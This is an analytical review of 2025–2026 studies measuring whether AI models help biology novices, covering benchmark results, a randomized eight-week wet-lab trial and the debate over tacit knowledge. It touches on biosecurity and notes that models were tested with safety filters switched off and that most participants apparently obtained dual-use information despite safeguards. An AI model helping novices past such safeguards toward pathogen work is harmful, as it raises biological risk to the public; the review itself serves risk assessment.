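The AI group averaged 0.534 on Long-Form Virology and the control group averaged 0.582, a difference well within chance. Zhang and colleagues suspect that they gave the control group too much help. Everyone received the published paper describing the method behind the problem and had two hours to study it before starting. Finding that paper would ordinarily have been a large part of the work, and models are good at it. One control participant wrote that this task needed a model less than other tasks did, because there was little information to look up.

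If this explanation is right, the AI helped on the other benchmarks largely by finding and digesting the relevant knowledge, and one well-chosen document can replace much of that help. A future study could test this by giving the paper to half of the participants in each group. Other explanations remain possible, since the task was also the longest and its six parts came in sequence. The AI group did better on the fourth part and worse on the second, third and fifth, which would be unexpected if the paper had simply made both groups equally good. With so few participants, that pattern could also be noise.

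In its summary of the study, Scale AI also attributes the result to the paper, but adds that the largest gaps appeared on longer, more complex tasks. That is true of one of the five-hour coding tasks but not of the 13-hour task, which is the closest in the study to a whole project.

The instructions given to human participants also mistakenly left out a required section of the final part, which accounted for three of that part's ten marking criteria. The researchers marked people on the remaining seven and models on all ten. Both groups of novices received the same instructions, so the omission can't easily explain why AI failed to help, unless AI would have helped most with the missing section. But it undermines the comparison with models working alone, as do two other differences. The models had to find the paper themselves, and two of the four refused most or all of the prompts, scoring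 zero for each refusal.

### Sure of the wrong answers

Novices in both groups were overconfident when nobody told them whether their answers were right. When participants said they were 100% confident, the AI group was right about 45% of the time and the control group about 35%.

The AI group was better calibrated, as Zhang and colleagues note, in the sense that its gap between confidence and accuracy was 55 points, compared with 65 for the control group. But people with AI claimed near-total confidence much more often, while control participants spread their ratings over the whole range. Suppose, for illustration, that the AI group was certain of 60 answers in every 100 and the control group of 20. The AI group would have been right on 27 of those answers and wrong on 33, and the control group right on 7 and wrong on 13. Among these answers, AI would have produced many more correct ones,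 but also many more mistakes that novices had no plan to check.

Certainty may even have been a better guide to accuracy for people without AI. Control participants scored 5% and 10% on the two tests mentioned above, but 35% of the answers they felt sure of were correct. The AI group scored 28% and 41% on the same tests, and only 45% of the answers they felt sure of were correct. This comparison is rough, because the confidence figures pool all the benchmarks and people may have felt certain mainly on the easier ones. Still, it suggests that AI improved novices' answers without giving them much ability to tell which ones were right.

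About 83% of the AI group's records include a mention of verifying something a model had produced, and about half include doubt over which model to believe. One participant noticed that two models contradicted each other on a virology question and consulted outside sources to settle it. Such disagreement is a useful warning, but users don't get it when the models agree on a wrong answer.

### Better without the novice

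On most of the benchmarks, the best model working alone outscored novices using models. It scored 49.2% on the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, compared with 25.3% for the assisted novices, and 60.5% on LAB-Bench, compared with 42.2%. A novice who simply copied that model's answers would have done much better than the average participant.

Zhang and colleagues think that novices trusted the models too little, and they report that participants who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. This probably explains part of the gaps, but novices would have had to second-guess the models extremely often for it to explain them fully. A novice whose own answers were right 5% of the time would have to overrule the best model on more than half of the questions to score 25.3%. Other things must have contributed. Participants didn't know which model was best, whereas the researchers could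 identify it afterwards from the scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most popular choice, received a third of all messages. Participants also prompted the models in different ways, and one noticed that a model's answer changed when the prompt included the answer choices.

Humanity's Last Exam is the exception. Assisted novices scored 27.8%, compared with 21.1% for the best model and 10.7% for the average one. The researchers take this as a sign that working back and forth with a model helps on more open-ended questions. The evidence for this is thin, partly because the study used only 18 questions from the exam. A score of 27.8% corresponds to five right answers, and with four the novices would have been about level with the best model. Some participants also found questions from this exam and one other benchmark posted online, so the researchers stopped collecting data on the exam early.

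People seemed to lower models' performance in the hacking contests too, but a person steering an agent through a network can at least choose a target. Someone answering a multiple-choice question has much less to add, because the question already sets out the problem and the relevant facts.

This makes the 2025 uplift figures a poor guide to how much later models could help a novice. In April 2026, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on several of the same benchmarks, without human users and with OpenAI's external content filter for biology switched off.

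| Benchmark | Novices with 2025 models | Experts | GPT-5.5 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 27.7% | 22.2% | 52.0% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3% | 31.0% | 64.7% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25.3% | 32.5% | 56.2% |

The columns don't match exactly, because Zhang and colleagues used only some of the questions (60 of the 322 in the virology test). Even so, GPT-5.5 beat every expert who had taken these three tests. A novice who only copied its answers would score roughly twice as high on two of them as the assisted novices did in 2025. Progress on these benchmarks has since been slower. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives a score of about 54% on the virology test, and SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes mixed changes in that model's biology scores rather than a clear improvement.

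### How far to trust the gain

Ten people produced all the answers to the written and multiple-choice questions. Giving each of them more questions makes the estimate for those ten more precise, but adds little information about how other novices would do. They were staff paid $28 an hour, mostly working in person, and some had experience testing models. A curious beginner at home without that experience might be worse at prompting, or might care much more about the result.

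Control participants may have tried less hard because they knew they had no AI. After each task, the researchers asked them which obstacles a model might have helped them overcome, which almost certainly reminded them that they lacked one. Participants could also stop once they felt they were no longer making progress, and they earned no more for a better answer. Zhang and colleagues point out that hourly pay removes the reason to cheat, but it also removes a reason to persist with a hopeless search. Part of the gap may therefore reflect discouragement in the control group.

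Leaked questions are a limited problem. They affected Humanity's Last Exam and, to a lesser degree, LAB-Bench. According to Mueller and Donoughe (2026), in *SecureBio AI*, the Human Pathogen and Molecular Biology tests and World Class Biology are not public, and the fourfold difference on the Human Pathogen test can't have come from finding its answers on the web. The change of models probably mattered even less. The researchers added Claude Opus 4 to the list of models when Anthropic released it halfway through the study, but only 11% of participants used it, and the researchers found no significant effect on the results.

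The claim about guardrails is the weakest in the study. Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of participants with AI had little difficulty getting dual-use information despite the safeguards. An AI system produced this figure by looking for complaints about refusals in what participants had written, so someone who met a refusal and didn't mention it would count as having had no difficulty. The percentages published for the AI group also fit a total of 77, more than the 57 people in the whole study, so the count probably includes some people more than once. The same exercise recorded an "LLM refusal" for 22% of the control group, which had no models, so either the coding was loose or the label covers more than refusals by a model.

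The same kind of analysis underlies the explanation for why AI helped, which is that models helped novices correct major errors. Such corrections appeared in an estimated 37 percentage points more of the AI group's responses than the control group's, with an interval from about 6 to 67. That estimate is hard to reconcile with the records, since only 17% of the AI group's contain any such correction, compared with 10% of the control group's. The scores don't depend on any of this coding, so they deserve much more confidence than the explanation of how participants achieved them.

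### What an answer key can show

Scoring answers against a key shows whether someone reached the right conclusion about a problem an expert wrote down. For some kinds of work, this is most of what matters. The Virology Capabilities Test covers practical troubleshooting, including tacit knowledge that people usually pick up by doing or watching. Being able to get a correct diagnosis of a failed experiment is a real gain for a novice, and the study is good evidence that AI provides it.

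But the person who wrote the question has already noticed that something went wrong and picked out the relevant details. In a laboratory, the novice has to do both before asking a model anything. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* similarly criticizes benchmarks built from images chosen for scientific papers, which may miss the failed experiments, unclear pictures and conflicting observations of ordinary laboratory work. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* argues that even the AI companies' tests of practical skills leave out many real-world complexities, so it is hard to know what a near-perfect score would mean.

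High scores also make a test less useful for telling models apart. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, applied item response theory, a statistical method that uses the pattern of right and wrong answers to estimate how difficult each question is and how well it separates strong performers from weak ones. They found that many benchmark tasks no longer provide any information about the best models. The recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks that are assumed to matter for real-world risk, but the scores can't be used to test that assumption. SecureBio built at least five of the eight benchmarks in the novice study, and Mueller and Donoughe, who lead its work, say that how scores translate into real-world risk is still an open question.

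*From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary on the two biology studies published that February, distinguishes knowing what to do from being able to do it. Zhang and colleagues tested knowledge, reasoning and design, while the laboratory trial tested physical execution. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports that AI gave novices in that trial no significant advantage in completing the core tasks. Manual skill is an obvious reason for the difference, but compounding errors could be another. Suppose a project depends on five independent decisions, and a novice with AI gets each one right 41% of the time, the rate on the Human Pathogen test. The chance of getting all five right is about 1%. Without feedback to show which decision was wrong, the novice would have to rely on confidence, which was a poor guide for the benchmark participants.

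## Laboratory work by novices: the Active Site trial

The benchmark study showed that AI helps novices answer questions about laboratory work, but it did not show that they can then do the work. Active Site, a research nonprofit that measures what AI can do in biology, tested this in the summer of 2025 with models of the same generation. It gave 153 novices eight weeks in a working laboratory, and about half of them had AI. Four people with AI and five without it completed the core tasks.

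The Active Site trial was the largest of its kind when its results came out in February 2026, and its design is strong. But there were only nine completions in total, so the main result is compatible with AI hindering novices, making no difference or helping them quite a lot. The results for single tasks and partial progress are more informative, and on these the AI group usually did a little better.

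### Eight weeks without a teacher

The trial ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025 in Cambridge, Massachusetts, with 39 four-hour sessions. Hong and colleagues report that an independent statistician randomly assigned 77 participants to have access to AI models and the internet, and 76 to have access to the internet alone. The two groups worked in separate spaces. About four in five participants were undergraduates, and 84% scored 10 or less on a 30-point survey of biology experience.

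Participants warmed up with pipetting, which means accurately measuring very small volumes of liquid. The other four tasks were keeping cells alive and growing (cell culture), assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning), producing a harmless virus, and measuring an amount of RNA, a molecule related to DNA. Cell culture, cloning and virus production made up the "core sequence". Completing all three was the main endpoint, because someone trying to build a virus from its genetic sequence would need all three skills.

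The researchers told participants what to achieve but not how. They had to find a method, learn to use the equipment and choose materials from a stock list that included irrelevant ones. Staff trained them in safety but gave no technical help. Participants could read online forums but not post questions, and they had no access to email or messaging. They could attempt a task as many times as they liked and work on several at once. However, some tasks opened later, and participants had to succeed in cell culture before attempting virus production.

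The AI group could use any current model from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, including o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, with the safety filters off. GPT-5 became available in the seventh week and Claude Opus 4.1 in the last week, so the results mostly reflect models that were available in June. Both groups had the same four hours of AI training beforehand.

Few people in the control group seem to have secretly used AI. In a survey at the end, 65 of the 76 members said they had never used it during the study, four admitted to using it once or occasionally, and seven gave no answer. Excluding the four who admitted it didn't change any conclusion.

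Hong and colleagues registered the trial publicly before participants began work. They registered the detailed analysis plan while the study was under way, but before anyone analysing the data knew who had been in which group. On the second day they relaxed the pipetting standard that participants had to meet to move on, because so many were failing. After the laboratory work ended, they lowered the success threshold for virus production, because the small amounts of material they had supplied made the original one unrealistic. They still didn't know which group had produced which samples, so they couldn't have chosen a threshold to favour either group, which is the usual concern when researchers change an endpoint after a study.

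### Who finished what

The table gives the results for everyone who entered the trial, including the 25 people who left early or missed too many sessions.

| Task | Control group | AI group | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 77.6% | 81.8% | 4.2 (−8.6 to 16.9) | 1.05 |
| Cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% | 13.6 (−1.8 to 28.1) | 1.25 |
| Molecular cloning | 18.4% | 15.6% | −2.8 (−14.9 to 9.2) | 0.85 |
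| Virus production | 11.8% | 18.2% | 6.3 (−5.2 to 17.8) | 1.54 |
| RNA measurement | 6.6% | 10.4% | 3.8 (−5.6 to 13.4) | 1.58 |
| Core sequence (cell culture, cloning and virus production) | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 (−9.9 to 6.9) | 0.79 |

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks but worse on the main endpoint, completing the whole core sequence, which depends on very few people. Fourteen people with AI produced the virus, compared with nine in the control group, but only four of the 14 completed the sequence, compared with five of the nine. Since only people who had succeeded in cell culture could attempt virus production, the other virus producers must not have succeeded at cloning. If two more of the AI group's virus producers had done so, that group would have been ahead on the main endpoint.

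Individual ability also mattered a great deal. If success at cloning had been unrelated to success at virus production, about two people in each group would have managed both. The actual numbers were at least five and four, so the same few capable people tended to succeed at both tasks. Participants who scored higher on a test of nonverbal reasoning were more likely to succeed at cell culture, but earlier biology experience made no detectable difference. With so few finishers, the results depend heavily on how many capable people random assignment put in each group.

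Cell culture provides the best evidence of uplift on a single task. The P value for the AI group's lead was 0.059, so if AI had no effect, chance would produce a lead at least this large about 6% of the time. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the success rates were 79.7% with AI and 62.5% without it, and the P value fell to 0.025.

That second result is statistically significant, but not by much. The gap is 11 people in both analyses (53 against 42 in the full groups, 51 against 40 among regular attenders), and it looks stronger in the smaller sample mainly because the people who dropped out seldom succeeded. The tests were also one-sided, so they could detect only a benefit from AI. Ordinary two-sided tests would give P values of roughly 0.1 and 0.05. The researchers also tested four tasks without adjusting for multiple tests. If a tool were useless, four independent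 tests would still have a 19% chance of producing at least one significant result at the usual 5% level.

The timing data make it more believable that AI helped with cell culture. Half of the AI group had succeeded by day 31, and half of the control group by day 45. Averaged over the whole study, the AI group succeeded about six days sooner, and those who succeeded typically needed three attempts with AI and four without. AI also seems to have sped up the pipetting warm-up, which typically took five attempts with AI and eight without. Hong and colleagues found no significant difference in speed on the other tasks. Because participants divided their time between tasks, finishing one sooner could partly reflect what they chose to work on.

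### A trial designed for a much larger effect

The researchers expected far more people to finish than did. Based on pilot work, they assumed that 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core sequence, and they calculated that about 75 people per group would give a 90% chance of detecting that difference. Outside forecasters also overestimated completion, with median predictions of 12% and 27% respectively, according to Parry, Williams and colleagues in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

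When planning the trial, the researchers assumed that 53% of participants without AI would succeed at cell culture, close to the 55% of the control group who did. They overestimated the control group's success on the other two core tasks, expecting 58.5% for cloning and 42% for virus production, compared with actual rates of 18% and 12%. They also expected AI to help most with cloning, raising success by 27 percentage points, but cloning was the only task on which the AI group did worse than the control group.

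Given the control group's 6.6% completion rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2, which would mean about 12% completion with AI. It had a 73% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 3, or about 17% completion. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling, the researchers would have needed at least 250 people per group, more than three times as many as they had. A trial that large would have been very hard to run, since the existing one took four people over a year of dedicated work, according to METR (2026).

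The trial rules out the effect the researchers expected in absolute terms, but not in relative terms. They assumed AI would raise the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points, but the 95% interval for the actual difference extends only to 6.9 points. They also assumed AI would multiply the completion rate by about 2.1, which falls within the interval for the risk ratio (0.24 to 2.62). The trial therefore doesn't exclude the possibility that AI doubled a novice's chance of finishing. Even with such a doubling, nearly nine in ten novices would not have had a complete result after eight weeks.

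### Pooling the tasks

Because so few people completed the core sequence, Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model. They assumed that each participant has a general level of skill and that the effects of AI on the different tasks are related but not identical. The estimate for each task therefore depends partly on the results of the others. For example, only 13 people succeeded at measuring RNA, so the model gives that task's own result limited weight and moves its estimate towards the average.

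In the model, AI multiplies the chance of success on a hypothetical "typical" task of this kind by an estimated 1.42. The 95% credible interval is 0.74 to 2.62, meaning that the true value has a 95% probability of being in that range if the model's assumptions hold. The probability that AI helps at all on such a task is 85.5%. For the core sequence, the estimate is 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35.

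The model's estimate of 1.32 is higher than the observed ratio of 0.79 because it depends mainly on the individual tasks, where the AI group usually did better. Four completions against five contain too little information to affect it much. Pooling makes the estimate for the core sequence more precise, nearly all of it at the lower end. The bottom of the interval rises from 0.24 to 0.69, which makes it look unlikely that AI seriously hurt performance. The top only falls from 2.62 to 2.35, so pooling adds little to what the main result showed about how large the benefit could be.

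The pooled estimate is weaker evidence than a registered test because the researchers devised the analysis after seeing the results. They turned to pooling because the main test had been uninformative, and they could have combined the tasks in several ways. They published the alternatives, chose between them by how well each predicted data left out of the fitting, and found that the pooled estimates were broadly similar. Still, an effect that appears only after the planned test has failed to find one needs confirming in a new trial.

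An estimate for a typical task may also hide differences between tasks. AI may have helped with cell culture but not with cloning, in which case an average over the two describes neither. Anyone who has to complete a whole sequence of tasks is limited by the hardest one, so a tool that helps with most tasks but not that one may hardly change the number of people who finish. The estimate of 1.42 reasonably summarizes how much mid-2025 models helped with laboratory tasks in general, but I would be wary of multiplying it across the steps of a project.

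### Getting further without finishing

Each task had a registered intermediate goal, called a milestone. More of the AI group reached it in cell culture (75% against 65%), cloning (29% against 24%) and RNA measurement (18% against 9%), though none of these differences was statistically significant. In virus production, 13% of each group reached the milestone. It was a poor measure of partial progress, because 14 people with AI completed the full task but only 10 reached the milestone, which was meant to be easier.

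Hong and colleagues then divided the four tasks after pipetting into 22 steps, starting with whether a person began the task at all. A larger share of the AI group completed 21 of them, and the only exception was the final step of cloning. (Active Site's own summary gives 16 of 17, apparently counting only the core tasks.)

The steps in each task depend heavily on one another, so 21 out of 22 is much weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. Independent steps would produce a result this lopsided by luck less than once in 100,000 tries. In these tasks, everyone who completes the fifth step has also completed the first four, so a group that has a few more people complete the early steps tends to stay ahead in the later ones. The researchers' analysis allows for this by using how far each person got in each task. It gives a probability of between 81% and 96%, depending on the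 task, that AI helped people get further, which is decent evidence of a benefit.

Some of the early steps, such as reporting that one had started and requesting materials, also required little skill. Part of the lead may therefore come from people with AI being readier to begin, much like the "onboarding" effect in RAND's trial of computer attacks. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reanalysed participants' records and transcripts and found that the step for requesting the correct materials was scored too generously and that the models often gave wrong advice.

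### How participants used the models

People in the AI group sent an average of 23 prompts a day and made fewer web searches than the control group. Individual use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens over the eight weeks. About 40% never uploaded an image, although a photograph of cells or equipment might have helped a model diagnose a problem. The true share may be lower, because the researchers could count uploads only to OpenAI's and Google's models, and Claude accounted for about a quarter of all use.

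Heavier users of the models were not clearly more successful at cell culture, the only task with enough successes for this analysis. Hong and colleagues take this as evidence against a simple relationship in which more AI use means better results, but the data are too uncertain to support a strong conclusion. An increase in use of one standard deviation was associated with 1.39 times the odds of success, with an interval from 0.71 to 2.73. Participants also chose how much to use the models. Someone whose cells keep dying has more reason to ask for help, which could hide a real benefit from asking.

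Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. Hong and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that watching a procedure may teach manual technique better than reading about it. But the trial compared YouTube with each model separately, so people who found AI most helpful may have split their answers among several models. The AI group did use the models more often than any single website.

Over the course of the study, participants with AI access came to think that it was helping them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups reported similar levels of effort and frustration, so the AI users' disappointment probably had more to do with the models than with the difficulty of the work.

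METR points to participants' low use of images as a sign that the trial may have underestimated how much the models could help a more practised user. The four hours of training had covered image tools, so knowing about them was evidently not enough to make participants use them. But the trial provides little direct evidence that practice would have helped, since participants who reported more prior experience with AI did not benefit detectably more from access to it.

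### Two smaller laboratory tests

Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States had published a pilot study, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, two months earlier. They asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to carry out a common three-day procedure with harmless bacteria. Five had OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five had only the internet. Each participant could make two attempts.

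Three people with AI and one without it finished on the first attempt. After two attempts, four people with AI and three without it had finished, and a laboratory instrument confirmed the intended product for three with AI and two without. If AI made no difference, random assignment would still give the AI group a first-attempt lead this large about a quarter of the time. Experts gave hints to anyone who got stuck, which probably raised success in both groups and may have reduced the gap between them. The researchers concluded that the control group found the task too easy for the trial to reveal much uplift.

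The pilot's observations of how people worked are more useful than its counts. In early sessions, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak, and it repeatedly told them to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. Volunteers found the voice and video distracting and mostly went back to text. The o1 model mostly avoided inventing buttons, but its answers were so long that reading them slowed people down. *Press the Red Button, Dave* (2026), a commentary on the pilot, points out that a confident mistake at the bench can waste hours and tempt a novice to improvise unsafely.

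The Los Alamos researchers recommend choosing a procedure that almost nobody in the control group can complete, so that AI has plenty of room to help. The danger is a floor effect, which occurred in the larger trial because its core sequence was almost that hard. The researchers also suggest splitting a procedure into independent segments, which is better because people who fail one segment can still attempt the next. The larger trial did this in part, but participants who couldn't keep cells alive never got to try virus production.

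They also argue that uplift studies should stop aiming for statistical significance and instead describe how AI changes what people do. With ten participants, that is the only realistic option. But description alone can't show that AI caused an improvement, and the Active Site trial recorded behaviour in detail while still comparing randomized groups.

Anthropic ran an even smaller test of basic laboratory procedures in 2024, with eight people. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports no sign of uplift, but says everybody did surprisingly well, including those with only the internet. The company took this as a hint that tacit knowledge may be less of a barrier than many experts believe, and helped fund the larger trial through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

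The larger trial supports that hint for one task. More than half of the control group succeeded at cell culture with no teacher and no AI, although biologists usually learn it from someone more experienced. Novices did much worse at cloning and virus production. Chan and colleagues, reviewing the field in September 2026, call the evidence for uplift in laboratory tasks mixed, which fits these three studies.

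### What the tasks left out

Participants worked in a laboratory that was already equipped and stocked, so the trial didn't test whether they could obtain materials or set up a facility. Hong and colleagues also made the cloning task simpler than it would be in practice, and participants did the tasks as separate exercises instead of one continuous project. So even the nine who completed the core sequence didn't show that they could make a virus from start to finish by themselves. The virus in the trial was harmless, and Active Site notes that it is simpler to make than some dangerous ones.

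These omissions make the success rates too optimistic as a guide to what novices could achieve alone, but they could make uplift look either smaller or larger than it is. If AI is good at planning purchases or choosing equipment, the trial left out a benefit. But if novices would get stuck at that stage with or without AI, its help with lab work would matter less.

Other restrictions made the work harder than it might be outside a study. Participants could work for only four hours a day, couldn't study the subject at home and had nobody to ask for advice. The eight-week limit may have mattered most. Half of the control group needed at least 45 days to succeed at cell culture, so many people had little time left for virus production. With a few more months, the AI group's early lead might have led to more completions, or the control group might have caught up.

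Even with random assignment, the results for individual tasks are also harder to interpret because participants chose what to work on, tasks opened at different times, and success at one task gave access to another. An AI group that did better at cell culture would have more people attempting virus production, so its higher success rate there doesn't necessarily mean that AI helped with virus production itself.

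AI companies contributed to the funding through the Frontier Model Forum, and a finding of little uplift is convenient for them. The forum and another funder, Sentinel Bio, each had a representative on the advisory board, which commented on the design and authorized publication. Hong and colleagues say the funders had no authority over the trial's design or conduct. Registration and concealed scoring protect well against a biased result, but they can't prevent a funder from influencing which questions researchers study.

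Hong and colleagues warn against using their estimate as a worst case, because models and the tools built around them have improved since the trial. The control group's results should stay useful for longer. METR argues that experts had disagreed about how much novices could do in a laboratory without AI, and that researchers now have a baseline for judging a future gain of, say, 15 percentage points. A new trial would still need its own control group, since different participants or a small change to the tasks could alter the success rate. But most of the costs are fixed, so adding a newer model to a trial would be relatively cheap, and METR proposes running such trials about every six months.

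## Why the laboratory novices failed

The weak result of the Active Site trial has two main explanations. The novices may have lacked tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that comes from doing or watching, or the models may have given them wrong advice. Both may be partly true, but they lead to different forecasts. If the main obstacle was a lack of tacit knowledge, more accurate models would have changed little. If it was bad advice, uplift should rise as the advice improves, even if novices are no more skilled.

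The trial's headline results don't show whether participants failed because their instructions were wrong or because they carried out correct instructions badly. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues from SecureBio and RAND re-examined the trial's records to see where people had gone wrong. They reconstructed participants' timelines, analysed their conversations with the models and checked their laboratory notebooks.

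### Where people dropped out

The reanalysis closely examines molecular cloning, the only task on which fewer people succeeded with AI than without it. Before starting the bench work, participants had to choose the right materials from a stock list and a suitable method for combining them, all of which they could do at a computer. Rodriguez and colleagues chose this step because the later work depended on it, because they expected the models to get it right given enough context, and because the notebooks made the outcome fairly easy to verify.

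In the original results, choosing materials hardly seemed to be an obstacle. Of the 77 people in the AI group, 60 requested materials, and 56 of those appeared to have chosen correctly. Only 12 completed the task, so 44 of the 56 seemed to have failed during the lab work.

Hong and colleagues recorded whether each person had requested the correct materials. This was a poor measure of whether people chose correctly, because many had requested several alternatives as well, and someone with no idea which items were needed could pass by ordering enough of them. Rodriguez and colleagues instead recorded which materials each person used in their last attempt before giving up or running out of time.

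| Stage of the cloning task | Original coding | Reanalysis |
|---|---|---|
| In the AI group | 77 | 77 |
| Requested materials | 60 | 60 |
| Made the right choice of materials | 56 | 33 |
| Also chose a suitable method | not counted | 29 |
| Completed the task | 12 | 12 |
| Success at the hands-on stage | 12 of 56 (21%) | 12 of 29 (41%) |

In the reanalysis, only 17 of the 65 people who failed did so after making the right choice, compared with 44 in the original coding. Another 31 began their last attempt with the wrong materials or the wrong method, so it would have failed however good their manual skills were. The remaining 17 never requested materials.

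Hong and colleagues had already reported, based on the transcripts, that models often recommended the wrong materials for cloning, and that people with AI sent their first request sooner than the control group but were no more likely to request the right things. The reanalysis adds a count of the people who acted on a wrong choice in the lab, which is much higher than the original coding implied.

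### What the 41% can't show

The 41% success rate at the hands-on stage may overstate how many novices would succeed if all of them had correct advice, because the 29 people behind that figure were not a random sample. They had worked out the right answer, recognized it when a model gave it to them, or asked a question good enough to get it. People who can do that may also be better at following a long procedure and noticing when it has gone wrong.

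The trial provides some evidence that general ability mattered this much. Each additional standard deviation on the nonverbal reasoning test was associated with 1.9 times the odds of succeeding at cell culture (95% interval 1.2 to 2.9). If the same holds for cloning, the 31 people who chose wrongly would probably have succeeded at a rate below 41% even with the right materials. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know how these people would have done, and say only that the rate "could be as high as 41%".

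Classifying people by their last attempt also introduces errors, which could go either way. If five of the 31 had used the right materials earlier, failed at the bench and then switched to something wrong, counting them as hands-on failures would lower the success rate to 12 of 34, or 35%. Someone who found the right combination in the final week and ran out of time also counts as a hands-on failure, although a few more days might have been enough. With only 29 people, chance alone gives the 41% a 95% interval of roughly 26% to 59%.

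Still, the figures allow a rough estimate of how much the wrong choices lowered the AI group's success rate. If all 31 had chosen correctly and then succeeded at the same rate as the other 29, about 13 more people would have completed the task, raising the AI group's success rate from 16% to 32%, compared with 18% in the control group. If they had succeeded at half that rate, about six more would have finished, raising it to 23%. Fixing this one step might therefore have produced an uplift of between zero and about 14 percentage points on cloning.

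The effect on the trial's main endpoint, completing all three core tasks, would have been smaller in absolute terms. Ten people in the AI group succeeded at everything except cloning. Even if all ten failed at cloning because of a wrong choice, a 41% success rate after correct advice would have added only about four completions. The AI group's total would then have been eight of 77, or 10%, compared with 7% in the control group. A trial of this size would very likely have missed that difference too.

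### Missing uplift and failure are different questions

Bad advice is a better explanation for why AI didn't help with cloning than for why novices failed at it. The control group had no AI, yet only 14 of its 76 members completed the task, almost the same proportion as in the AI group. The counts in the reanalysis cover only people with AI, so they don't show whether the control group made the same wrong choices or got stuck somewhere else. If it made the same choices, the models didn't make the novices' choices worse, but failed to help at the point where a computer should have been most useful. That would also explain why the trial's designers were so wrong to expect the largest uplift in cloning.

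AI seems to have helped most with cell culture, which depends on careful handling and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy. That also counts against a simple version of the tacit-knowledge explanation, because if the trouble were that text can't teach manual skill, AI should have helped least with this task. Hong and colleagues found that participants could get usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture but struggled to get them for cloning, where the models also had to analyse data. Active Site similarly sees signs that the models modestly helped novices with tasks that involve tacit knowledge. The evidence is not strong, since the cell culture result was borderline and the difference between the two tasks could be chance.

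But manual skill, or something like it, clearly mattered too. Of the 29 people who went to the bench with a workable plan, 17 (59%) still failed, even though they had up to eight weeks of access to the models, a simplified task and a laboratory that had been equipped for them. Some of those 17 may have received bad advice from the model about the bench work, even though their choice of materials was correct. Slow feedback may also have contributed. The records are a less reliable guide to why people stopped than to where they stopped.

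### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Part of the disagreement arises because people use "tacit knowledge" to mean very different things. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, an essay that SecureBio published in October 2026, Jia, Bostock and Mak distinguish three kinds. "Weak" tacit knowledge is expert judgment that someone could write down but usually hasn't. "Somatic" tacit knowledge is bodily skill, such as muscle memory. "Communal" tacit knowledge belongs to a group whose members coordinate their expertise, so no single person has all of it.

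Jia and colleagues then rank laboratory skills by how long they take to learn. Manual techniques take days with supervision and weeks without it. Carrying out a whole procedure in order and on time takes weeks to months, as does recognizing common failures. Adapting a procedure to local conditions takes months to years, and diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years. Jia and colleagues concede that the harder skills are a real barrier for novices. But they argue that the simplest routes to misuse need only the easier skills, and that people in biosecurity are wrong to treat all of these skills as a single high barrier.

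The essay notes that US universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and related sciences in 2022, and that some 7,500 students, including high-schoolers, take part each year in iGEM, an international competition in engineering biological systems. Amateurs also work in community laboratories or build their own. These figures show that basic skills are common, but they are weak evidence about novices working alone. Most students chose the subject and have teachers, working equipment and classmates to copy. The essay's own estimates treat supervision as the difference between days and weeks.

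The control group in the Active Site trial is much better evidence, because its members had an equipped laboratory but nobody to teach them. More than half succeeded at cell culture in eight weeks of half-days, which fits the essay's estimate for manual techniques. Fewer than one in five succeeded at cloning, which fits the estimate of weeks to months for running a whole procedure. The trial supports the claim that some skills are easier to pick up than experts assumed. It also shows that two months can be too short for most beginners to learn a skill described as "easy to learn". Nearly all the participants had too little biology experience for the trial to show what a year of practice would do.

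*Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), by the political scientist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, makes the best-known case for the other side. Jia and colleagues link to it as an example of the view they oppose. Drawing on archives and interviews with former American and Soviet weapons scientists, she argued that biological weapons programmes rarely achieved what their investment should have produced. Besides money and materials, she argued, programmes needed experienced people who worked together for years, under managers who let them share knowledge.

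It is debatable how far that history applies to a novice with a chatbot. State programmes often attempted more than a lone amateur would, so some of their difficulties came from harder goals. But their trained scientists also struggled, and there is little reason to expect a beginner to have an easier time. The trial tested communal knowledge least, because each participant worked alone on separate exercises, so its results do not weaken the strongest part of Ouagrham-Gormley's argument. Zhang and colleagues' benchmark study suggests that AI may lower the tacit-knowledge barrier, but they also treat transfer to the laboratory as an open question.

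#### RAND's argument from words

In the RAND paper *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) go further than SecureBio. They argue that much of what people call tacit knowledge can be broken down into elements that a model can describe, so safety assessments that count on tacit knowledge as a barrier create a false sense of security. One of their cases is a Norwegian ultranationalist who managed complex chemical work. They also held long dialogues with three models from 2024 about a biological procedure and judged the models' guidance accurate.

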